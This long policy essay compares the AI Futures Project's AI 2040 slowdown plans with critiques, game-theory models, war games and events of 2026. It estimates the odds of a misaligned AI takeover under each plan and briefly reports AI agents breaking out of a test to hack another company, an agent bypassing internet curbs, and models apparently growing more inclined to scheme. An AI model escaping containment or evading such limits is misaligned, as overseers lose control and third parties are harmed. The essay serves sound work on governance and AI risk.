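The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If a government carried it out well, the plan might gain more time than Plan C. But they think the risk of war is high, and that even a well-executed Plan B would be significantly worse than a deal or a shutdown. They also worry that a government would adopt the sabotage without the slowdown, which would bring all the dangers of racing, plus an early conflict and more power for the president.

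Lifland distinguishes a version that uses physical force from one that uses cyberattacks and disrupts supply chains. He estimates that AI would take about three years to go from automated coding to being capable of a takeover under the first version, and about two under the second.

### A deal or a halt

In Plan A, the president declares that the race must end, and China accepts his offer, partly because it fears what America might do with superintelligence. Both countries stop training new models while they count their chips and set up inspections. Research restarts in the open in 2030. AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035, and the world then holds it at that level for five years while people and AIs work on alignment. In 2040, regulators start letting AI advance towards superintelligence again. By then, people are handing over so many institutions and so much equipment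 to AIs that they could no longer shut all the AIs down.

This is slow only compared with the other branches. The economy still grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. The authors don't treat success as guaranteed. They write that Plan A works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". The blogger thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that they also consider other ways it could go, such as China cheating aggressively or regulators approving a flawed argument that a system is safe.

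In Plan S, a new president says that "what we need is for nobody to build god" and seeks a global moratorium. China agrees. Governments track most of the existing chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, about twice as much as before, because chips that used to train models now run them.

By the end of 2030, the moratorium covers 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power and every factory that makes advanced chips. Covert AI projects using undeclared chips appear in many places. But AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and talented people leave the field. Progress slows to a tenth of its old speed or less.

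Hamamoto called Plan S an extreme option in the first version of his explainer but later corrected himself. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A, but they recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to break down eventually.

### Lifland's estimates

The first three columns of numbers below are Lifland's medians, assuming somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. They cover good and bad ways of carrying it out. "Takeoff" is the time from an automated coder to an AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of estimates from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt of how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto reported all the figures on 4 October 2026.

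| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | About 3 years with physical force, 2 with cyber means | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spending the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
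| D: racing | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shutdown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "Other" |

These numbers are Lifland's judgements, since there is no large set of attempted slowdowns from which to calculate how often countries survive. He writes that he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The numbers are most useful for showing what he believes.

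Extra time explains only part of the differences in the plans' chances of avoiding a takeover. Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet Lifland thinks it raises the chance from 25 to 40 per cent. Using physical force against China adds about a year and a half compared with Plan C+, but raises the chance by only five points. Lifland must therefore think that how people use the time matters a lot. In Plan D, safety researchers get 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing power for a year and put in 200 person-years of work. In Plan A, they get 200,000 times as much computing power and put in a million person-years, although takeoff is only six times as long.

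The gap between the two outcome columns covers futures that avoid a misaligned takeover but still go badly or fall well short of great, such as one where a dictator controls the AIs. If a great future requires avoiding a misaligned takeover, the chance of a great future after avoiding one is 42/72, or 58 per cent, under Plan A. It is 50 per cent under Plans B and C, 56 per cent under C+ and 40 per cent under Plan D. So most of Plan A's advantage over Plans B and C comes from keeping control of the AIs rather than from what people do afterwards.

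The other authors might explain the advantage differently. They estimate the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81 per cent, under looser assumptions than Lifland's. Even the highest estimate leaves a 19 per cent chance of takeover, about the same as the 20 per cent Greenblatt gives for the Plan C branch. The two numbers come from different parts of the project and may rest on different assumptions. But if they are comparable, Greenblatt's estimates make Plan A hardly any safer from misaligned AI than Plan C, and his reasons for preferring it would have to be mostly about war and the concentration of power.

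### A good plan that probably won't happen

All five authors who gave odds think racing is the most likely plan. Larsen gives it 50 per cent, Kokotajlo and Dean 30 each, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. Hamamoto thinks the world is closest to Plan D, and thezvi calls it the path "we were on before Mythos and mostly are still on". Mythos is an Anthropic model whose abilities drew a government response.

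It is easy to confuse the odds that a plan happens with the odds that it works. The 42 per cent in the table is Lifland's chance of a great future *if* somebody attempts Plan A. Hamamoto had at first reported it as the team's estimated chance of success. To find the chance that Plan A both happens and leads to a great future, a reader has to multiply:

- **Plan A:** between 3% × 42% = 1.3% and 15% × 42% = 6.3%
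- **Plan D:** between 25% × 10% = 2.5% and 50% × 10% = 5%

The two plans add similar amounts to the total chance of a great future because the worse plan is more likely to happen. But a president choosing between them should compare 42 per cent with 10 per cent, since his choice determines which plan the country attempts.

An activist can only make one plan somewhat more likely. If she moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of a great future rises by 10% × (42% − 10%), or 3.2 percentage points. The chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover rises by 4.7 points.

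That is probably too generous to her. A government that would choose Plan A on its own is probably more competent than one that drifts into a race, so some of the difference between 42 and 10 may be due to the government rather than the plan. If she persuades a careless government to try Plan A, she should expect less. The sum also combines Lifland's view of how the plans would turn out with other people's views of how likely the plans are.

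Two other estimates for Plan A can look inconsistent with the table. One is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it happens, which mostly overlaps with the table's 3 to 15 per cent. The difference could easily come from when the estimates were made, or from how closely events must follow the scenario to count as Plan A. The other is Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe under Plan A. This is harder to reconcile, because the authors' estimates in the supplement imply a 19 to 30 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover alone. The most likely explanation is that Kokotajlo's estimate assumes governments carry out the plan fairly well, while the supplement's estimates include cases where they carry it out badly.

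Greenblatt agrees that Plan A probably won't happen, but thinks it is worth pushing for anyway. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, he says the plan still works reasonably well if governments do only part of it or do it badly, and that strong transparency and verification would help a lot on their own. If he is right, Plan A is more likely to lead to something useful than to happen in full.

### Whether to stop altogether

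Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. In Plan A, people spend years working on alignment with the help of AIs, and he thinks they would probably agree on wrong answers. He suspects the right answer is that nobody should try to reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he thinks people who had spent a decade preparing to do so would be unlikely to accept that.

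In remarks that thezvi quotes, Soares says that attempting Plan A might still produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. An especially competent and lucky world could start with Plan A, notice the warning signs and stop.

The authors' main objection to Plan S is that even a well-implemented shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. By then, alignment researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A because they would have had only the old models to study. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, also thinks the biggest risk is that a deal will fall apart because it moves too slowly. His examples are the nuclear agreements between America and Russia, which held for decades before they lapsed, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

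The authors concede that Plan S is simpler and so harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to ruin. They think the choice depends on how long an agreement between America and China would last and how hard alignment is. Suppose an agreement would last 12 years. If alignment takes 10 years of work with increasingly capable models, Plan A succeeds and Plan S wastes the time. If alignment takes 50 years, Plan A reaches its final stage with the problem unsolved, while Plan S at least hasn't brought the world closer to superintelligence when the agreement ends.

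One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch thread proposed removing the danger of a collapse by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. He expected that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, even if everybody started racing the day the agreement ended. Governments could use those years to negotiate another agreement. He also thought the world might become more peaceful and democratic during a long pause, as Europe has since 1926.

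Someone on the authors' side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would have little strategic value in Plan A but might have a lot if everybody else had given up their chips. By 2040, it might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times better and be a few years from fully automating AI research.

The reader answered that hidden chips would mostly break after about five years, with no factories to replace them. He thought spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of finding such a project, and that countries willing to blow up their own chip machines would then bomb it. He added that a secret superintelligence would still need to build robots and drones, which would be conspicuous in a world with few of either. The reply had already acknowledged that the answer wasn't obvious either way.

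Plan S as written may have the opposite problem. Another reader in the AI Futures Project's thread pointed out that if chip factories keep growing and research on better chips continues during the shutdown, the world will have far more computing power when the race restarts. AI could then improve much faster than it would have without the shutdown. He thought this might make the whole plan harmful and suggested reducing the number of factories and banning research on more efficient chips.

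Supporters of a long shutdown also need something useful to do with the time. A third reader suggested making people smarter, so that a wiser generation could decide whether to build superintelligence. One author replied that substantially raising everyone's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything went extremely quickly. He was also unsure that smarter people would be more careful, since many very intelligent people already work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

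### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

Under Plan A, the world can build enormous data centres but tries to slow the improvement of algorithms. Someone who had worked on *AI 2040* for months proposed the reverse, called Plan A\*, in the AI Futures Project's launch thread. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and expect algorithms to keep improving, but much more slowly, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. He thought this alone would, in many cases, give the world 15 to 30 more years.

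The best argument for Plan A\* is that governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry made this argument with his own short scenario. An Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI more pleasant to use, but describes the method too vaguely for anybody to reproduce it. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, a European company and two American ones appear to have copied the method. The President is busy with a war and a speech about the fish when a later test suggests that the models may be getting more inclined to scheme.

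The reader concluded that regulators couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. His story is a good example of scenario scrutiny, applied to Plan A, whose authors recommend the method. It also tests a part of the plan that has to work. According to another participant in the thread, Dean accepted in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because making all research public won't slow it enough.

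The AI Futures Project prefers progress through more computing power to progress through better algorithms, because governments can switch off or destroy a data centre but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. Better algorithms also help a covert project that can copy them. Suppose the declared data centres have 10 million chips, a covert project has 100,000, and the declared projects then become 100 times more powerful. Doing this by adding chips would take them to a billion and leave the covert project no stronger. But if they do it with better algorithms that the covert project can copy, its 100,000 chips can do what 10 million did at the start.

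The comparison changes if the agreement collapses openly. Under Plan A\*, the countries start racing with only 10 million chips, which limits how fast they can go. They have a billion under Plan A, unless each side destroys its own data centres as planned to stop the other from seizing them. Someone in the thread, apparently one of the authors, ranked Plan A\* among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

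## How governments are assumed to behave

Largely the same team wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but the American and Chinese governments behave very differently from one scenario to the other. In *AI 2027*, each government does what the authors thought it probably would do. In *AI 2040*, China and the other foreign governments still do what the authors think they probably would, but America does what the authors think it should.

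### Two governments that race

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. To catch up, the Chinese leader merges the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a Centralized Development Zone, a secure complex at a nuclear power station. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the zone has cut its connections to the outside world.

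Each move makes sense for the government that makes it. A country with few chips has a lot to gain from stealing a finished model, and the victim has good reason to retaliate. Together, though, these moves leave America with such a short lead that OpenBrain's committee is very reluctant to give it up by slowing down, so the race continues.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China, which is behind, offers a treaty and America turns it down. Plan A instead depends on the leading country proposing the deal.

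### A president who chooses well by stipulation

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040* is deliberately a bit optimistic about the American government's choices. *AI 2040* assumes that America offers the deal, so it only has to explain why China would accept.

The inspections show how much the outcome depends on this stipulation. In Plan C, the talks fail because America won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, whereas in Plan A both countries accept each other's inspectors. The two branches begin from the same events, so China starts with the same interests and fears in both. The main difference is whether America agrees to be inspected. A reader who doubts Plan A because China seems too stubborn therefore has more reason to doubt that America would agree.

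The assumption is fair, because anyone writing a recommendation has to suppose that somebody follows it. But it means *AI 2040* gives no evidence that a real president would let Chinese officials watch America's most valuable technology at work.

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave three arguments for why a president should support a slowdown. He thinks each could persuade someone who rejects the other two. First, AI could escape everybody's control. Second, a chief executive or president who did control it could become a dictator, which should bother an official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy. Third, a country that believed it was about to lose everything might start a war.

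Kokotajlo admits that the argument about dictatorship is weakest for the people with the most say, because a president or the head of an AI company might be tempted to race and take the power for himself. Kokotajlo responds that neither can be sure of winning a struggle with the other. This gives a nervous president a reason to want a deal, but a president who is confident of winning could ignore it.

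### Why China might say yes

In *AI 2040*, China has the same worries as America. AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and the leadership can't rule out that it will kill everyone. China is also in second place, so an enforced tie would improve its position, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

Under Plan A, America would also publish its research, giving Chinese companies the recipes for the best models. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession" and thinks it makes it more plausible that China would accept the deal. In exchange, the deal would lock in some of America's advantage in computing power. He has no strong opinion about the exact terms and expects diplomats to trade concessions until both sides find the deal acceptable.

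He doesn't think China would accept today. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse as long as they believe both. They could change their minds about the danger after more incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Or they could realise that they won't catch up before superintelligence arrives.

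Decent evidence suggests that China would find it hard to catch up. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that China's top models were several months or more behind America's and that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese companies back. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend a total of $650 billion in one year. But a gap of several months is small enough that a hopeful official in Beijing could think China can close it.

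### When slowing down beats racing

A simple model shows how these beliefs fit together. Suppose each government rates the possible futures from 0 to 100. Winning the race and keeping control of the AI scores 100, and a slowdown that both sides honor scores 60. Losing to a rival who keeps control scores 20, and a catastrophe, meaning an AI takeover or a world war, scores 0.

Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* a country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The race's expected value to that country is then (1 − *p*) × (100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)), or (1 − *p*) × (20 + 80*q*).

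In an example with invented numbers, both governments put *p* at 30 per cent and give America a 75 per cent chance of winning. The race is then worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to America and 0.7 × 40 = 28 to China. Inspectors catch any cheating early, so a country that breaks the agreement adds only five percentage points to its chance of winning before the other starts racing too.

| | China slows down | China races |
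|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | America 60, China 60 | America 53, China 31 |
| **America races** | America 59, China 25 | America 56, China 28 |

America does best by racing if China races and by slowing down if China slows down, though in the second case slowing down is better by only one point. China also does best by matching America, and it gains much more from the deal. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which both countries prefer that both slow down, but each wants to do so only if it can count on the other.

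Inspections make the slowdown stable in this example. Without them, a country that cheated might win outright before anyone noticed, which would be worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Each country would then be tempted to break the agreement and would know that the other was tempted too.

The table leaves out the option of obeying the agreement in public while running a covert project. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10 per cent chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that China wouldn't find it worthwhile. A reader replied that China would benefit whatever happened to the project, because the agreement slows America down.

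China gains from slowing America, but it gets that benefit by keeping the agreement. A covert project adds only a small chance of winning. In the model, it gives China a 10 per cent chance of raising its score from 60 to 70, which is worth one point. Getting caught restarts the race and lowers China's score by 29 points, from 60 to 31. The project is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 3.5 per cent. A government that puts a much higher value on winning would accept a greater risk.

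The next table shows what the race is worth to a government, depending on how dangerous it thinks racing is and whether it expects to win. The agreement is still worth 60.

| | Racing has a 30% risk of catastrophe | Racing has a 10% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects to win (75%)** | 56: prefers the deal | 72: prefers the race |
| **Expects to lose (25%)** | 28: prefers the deal | 36: prefers the deal |

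A government refuses a deal only if it thinks both that racing is fairly safe and that it will win. Kokotajlo attributes both beliefs to China's current leaders. Americans can easily hold them too, since they really are ahead. When an interviewer asked which country was less likely to end up wanting a deal, Kokotajlo said probably the United States, though he had no strong opinion. He thinks Americans are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but also more likely to look at their lead and decide to keep going.

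The two governments can also hold incompatible beliefs. If each gives itself a 75 per cent chance of winning and puts the risk at only 10 per cent, both will refuse a slowdown, although at least one must be overestimating its chances.

### Why a checked deal can still fall apart

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets access to the best research and who inspects buildings linked to the military. Washington would find it hardest to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. But a deal that kept America far ahead would look like containment to Beijing.

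In the model, America and China have to divide the 120 points that the agreement creates. With a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, America needs more than 59 and China more than 31, or one of them will cheat. That leaves about 30 points to bargain over. If the risk is 10 per cent, the minimums rise to about 76 and 40, and only four or five points remain. A deal is still possible, but it has to be very favourable to America, and the negotiators have to find it. Friedman would add that real concessions are harder to divide than points, since America can't easily publish only part of an algorithm, for example.

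His main objection is that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders, its technology and its relative power change. Suppose one president thinks a race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and signs the agreement, and the next thinks the chance is 10 per cent. The race is now worth 72 to America instead of 56, and the new president wants to leave. Even if the inspectors do their jobs perfectly, they can only tell China that he has left.

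Friedman notes that the authors' analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or a little over 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. The authors therefore don't claim that verification solves the problem, but they do think the agreement would create its own support. Kokotajlo argues that the reasons to stay would get stronger every year, because a breakdown would destroy the data centres that countries had built since signing and set their economies back. This answers Friedman only if leaders believe that the destruction would happen and would hurt them as much as their rivals.

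Friedman also thinks *AI 2040* wrongly treats Chinese reluctance as ignorance that will disappear once the danger is obvious. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI in an international system that exposes their research and weakens the Communist Party. In the model, such leaders would score the agreement well below 60. If they scored it 25, they would refuse even if they expected to lose the race. Kokotajlo's two changes of mind wouldn't be enough. This seems to me the hardest of Friedman's points to answer with better inspections.

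Friedman thinks Plan A wrongly assumes that the United States and China each have the strengths of both. He argues that a US president can't quickly reorganise an industry in which private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims and the Senate has to consent to treaties. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is bad at independent auditing and at disclosing military activity truthfully.

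He prefers to begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, along with domestic laws that can survive a change of government. Plan A could then be a distant endpoint. This would require less of both governments at the start, but it would also take longer, which is a serious drawback if the AI Futures Project is right that only a few years remain.

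### Everyone else

Most governments play a small part in Plan A. The United States and China make the deal, and other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI alone.

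Kokotajlo gives other countries a somewhat larger role. He says America and China would consult them from the beginning, and that most major countries would join a body called the Consortium within a year or two. He admits that the scenario is vague about how these negotiations go and how much power each country ends up with.

The vagueness matters because some of these countries make things that neither America nor China can easily replace. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Alexander describes the chipmaking countries other than America and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman thinks Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would use their position to bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Taiwan would have an especially strong reason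 to bargain, since it would be joining an agreement with a government that claims its territory.

Plan A also needs countries to host foreign data centres that a rival could seize if the deal collapsed. The scenario suggests Canada and Mongolia. When his interviewer doubted that Canadians would accept this, Kokotajlo replied that the two powers could choose another country, and that plenty would want the money and influence. He is probably right that some country would volunteer. But one hosting data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have its own interests in a crisis, which the scenario doesn't explore much.

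### Outpacing China

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also treats the American government as the main decision-maker, but wants it to make a different decision. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) has two scenarios, and American policy on chips and models determines which one happens.

In the good scenario, the US government has tightened its controls on chip exports, stopped most smuggling and cut off Chinese companies' access to banned chips in foreign data centres. It has also made it harder to distil models, that is, to train one model on another's answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the bad scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out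 of them by adopting them faster in its economy, army and cyber forces.

China makes few real choices in either story. It always tries to catch up by whatever means are available, and American policy determines how far it gets. *AI 2040* portrays China less simply, as able to accept or refuse an offer. The simpler portrayal fits some of the evidence that Anthropic cites, including federal charges over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors and stop them from copying its models.

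Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about safety and thinks the talks have the best prospects when America has a large lead. The model above partly supports this, because a bigger lead makes the race worse for China, so China should accept worse terms. But a bigger lead also makes the race better for America, which could then reject a deal. If America's chance of winning rises from 75 to 95 per cent, the risk of catastrophe at which it prefers the deal rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

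Anthropic might reply that a lead makes racing safer, since companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models without proper testing. That is plausible, and it would lower *p*. Whether it lowers *p* enough depends on what the leader does with its extra months. *AI 2040* objects to Plan C because it expects the leader to spend too few of those months on safety.

Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because of smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where its companies' smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it has declared them all, and America will suspect a covert project. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. He could therefore support stricter enforcement alongside Anthropic, though Anthropic's aim would be to keep China behind and his would be to make it possible for China to show America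 all its chips one day.

Anthropic calls the competition a race but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line after which somebody has won for good. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, superintelligence is very nearly that finish line. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the idea that self-improving AI will soon produce a machine that rules the world. He thinks this idea has led America to spend too much, worry too much about controlling chips and become an unfriendly partner. If he is right, winning is worth much less than 100 and losing is much better than 20, so neither country has much reason to race or to accept intrusive inspections.

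Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the story that America is in an AI race because it served them. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". The story may be true even though it serves the companies, but telling the government that it is in a race makes it more likely to act as if it were.

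### MIRI's four scenarios

In May 2025, MIRI's researchers described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favour one of these, a halt. In the Light-Touch scenario, governments regulate about as little as they do now. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI itself and to take control of AI development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by attacking, or threatening to attack, each other's projects.

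In MIRI's preferred scenario, Off Switch and Halt, governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them to stop frontier development together. This requires a different kind of agreement from Plan S, in which the president wants a moratorium from the start. Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree that they might one day need to stop, and could build the off switch before deciding whether to use it.

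The sabotage scenario also has supporters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which any country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. (This is the same Wang connected with the newspaper advertisement.) Each government has to believe that the other would carry out its threat and be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research, but they don't need to trust each other or sign an agreement. In Plan B of *AI 2040*, similar behaviour escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage and brings the two countries close to war.

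MIRI sorts its four scenarios by how governments cooperate or act against each other, and lists the most important research questions for each. It doesn't give a timeline of how an actual president would move from one scenario to another. This makes the scenarios less vivid than the AI Futures Project's, but it also means MIRI doesn't have to assume that anyone chooses well.

### What people do when they play governments

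Researchers can't experiment on real governments, so they run war games in which people play them. Kokotajlo says the AI Futures Project has run about 100 of these games. In quite a few, though not most, America and China agree to something extreme, such as unplugging their data centres until they understand what is going on. They usually do this too late, after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue.

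This gives him some hope that governments in a crisis will consider options they would laugh at today. He compares it with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Their staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. But the two countries had an enemy that was already attacking, so the danger was obvious. If governments need an equally obvious threat before they cooperate on AI, the war games suggest that it may come too late.

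Intelligence Rising is a separate game in which players play governments and companies developing AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions over four years. They report that races were destabilising and that players often made international agreements, but the agreements were hard to maintain. This is close to what Friedman would predict.

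Both sets of games are weak evidence about how often real governments would cooperate. Kokotajlo gave his impression of the results but no counts. The Intelligence Rising findings are facilitators' observations, with no comparison group. In both, the organisers decide how dangerous the AI is and how quickly it improves, which can push players towards a treaty. A player who shuts down America's data centres also doesn't have to answer to shareholders, generals or voters. The games are better evidence of how an agreement might fail, because a failure that happens among a few people in a room could also happen between governments.

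### Regulating at home first

In Plan A, America takes little important action on AI until it has a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this part of the scenario, because he thinks China would be more likely to join a system that America had already started to build.

Kokotajlo changed his mind partly because of Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic issues might drive each country's AI policy more than the race does. In Kokotajlo's version of the criticism, *AI 2040* is "too DC-brained". People in Washington assume that America can't regulate AI unless China does the same, so *AI 2040* proposes a deal designed to satisfy them. But much of the American public already wants strict rules, whatever other countries do.

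In July he outlined for 80,000 Hours a looser version of the limit he later proposed to the Senate. It would let companies use 20 per cent of their computing power for research and training. He guessed that this might slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and that China would catch up only a little because so much of its progress depends on American work.

If China's AI progress depends on America's, the first payoff table is too pessimistic about America slowing down first. It gives America 53 points for slowing down while China races, compared with 56 if both race. But if America slowed down, China would have to slow down too. This argument gets weaker as China gets better at doing its own research, and no one outside the companies and intelligence services knows how much of China's progress comes from American work.

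Domestic regulation also helps with some of Friedman's objections. A law passed by Congress is harder for the next president to abandon than a predecessor's promise, and a regulator that has already inspected American data centres will know what to ask for when inspecting Chinese ones. Domestic regulation doesn't address China's reasons for keeping foreigners out.

### The record in 2026

Real governments and companies have started to provide some evidence of how they behave. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree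 on trade, AI cooperation*.

This makes it harder to claim that the two countries would never discuss the subject. They are talking earlier than they do in *AI 2040*, where the offer comes in 2029. But a dialogue requires little of either side, and the announcement contains no limit on AI development. Trump also doesn't yet seem much like the president in Plan A. A few days after the announcement, he promised that he would never "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

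Trump's domestic policy is also less strict than Kokotajlo wants. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, so any of the companies can stop complying without breaking the law.

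Even so, the administration has shown that it can change course quickly. Kokotajlo points out that it went from opposing all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, because officials worried that people could get around the model's safeguards. He thinks this shows that a government can recognise a problem and act on it. But restricting one American company's product is much easier than reorganising the industry and negotiating with China.

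The companies have moved further than *AI 2040* expected. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan D, racing, was until recently more or less what the companies said they would do. Then about 1,000 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging and summed up the companies' position as "How about not plan D?"

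They have also paused some of their own work. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after more trouble with its agents, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

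A leading company will sometimes slow down without a law or a treaty, which someone who took Plan D literally wouldn't have predicted. The pauses came after incidents, as agreements usually do in the war games, but these incidents were small enough for everyone to survive. Each company decided for itself when to stop and could start again whenever it chose. Neither America nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and in Plan C the talks fail over that demand.

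## What a slowdown agreement would require

A pause between rival governments can't be as informal as the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The governments have to agree on what stops, what may restart, who decides when it is safe to go further, and what each side can do if the other cheats. Plan A answers these questions year by year, though some of its answers are much firmer than others.

### From the first pause to 2040

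In the scenario, the United States and China declare in 2029 where their AI chips are, let each other's inspectors in and stop training new models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this pause lasts about six months. Engineers convert existing data centres so that they can only run finished models, and start building new data centres where outsiders can watch the training. Customers keep the AIs they already have. If the conversion equipment weren't ready, he says, the two countries could begin by unplugging their machines and sending people to check that the chips were cold. They could do that today, but it would also stop everything the chips were doing for customers.

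Other countries join through the Consortium, where governments bargain over what to ban everywhere. Each country regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo says the misunderstanding of Plan A that bothers him most is that it creates a global regulator. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research nonprofit Forethought, companies can research new algorithms but have to publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

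Training restarts in 2030 under a limit on how capable a model may be. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, America and China raise the limit together and at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models, and people anywhere in the world can use them. A company that reaches the limit first can sell its model a little sooner, but it can't use its lead to pull further ahead.

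The limit covers methods as well as finished models. In the AI Futures Project's story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. This would be worth a lot of money. But regulators approve models by testing them before release, and the tests would mean little if a model could change afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

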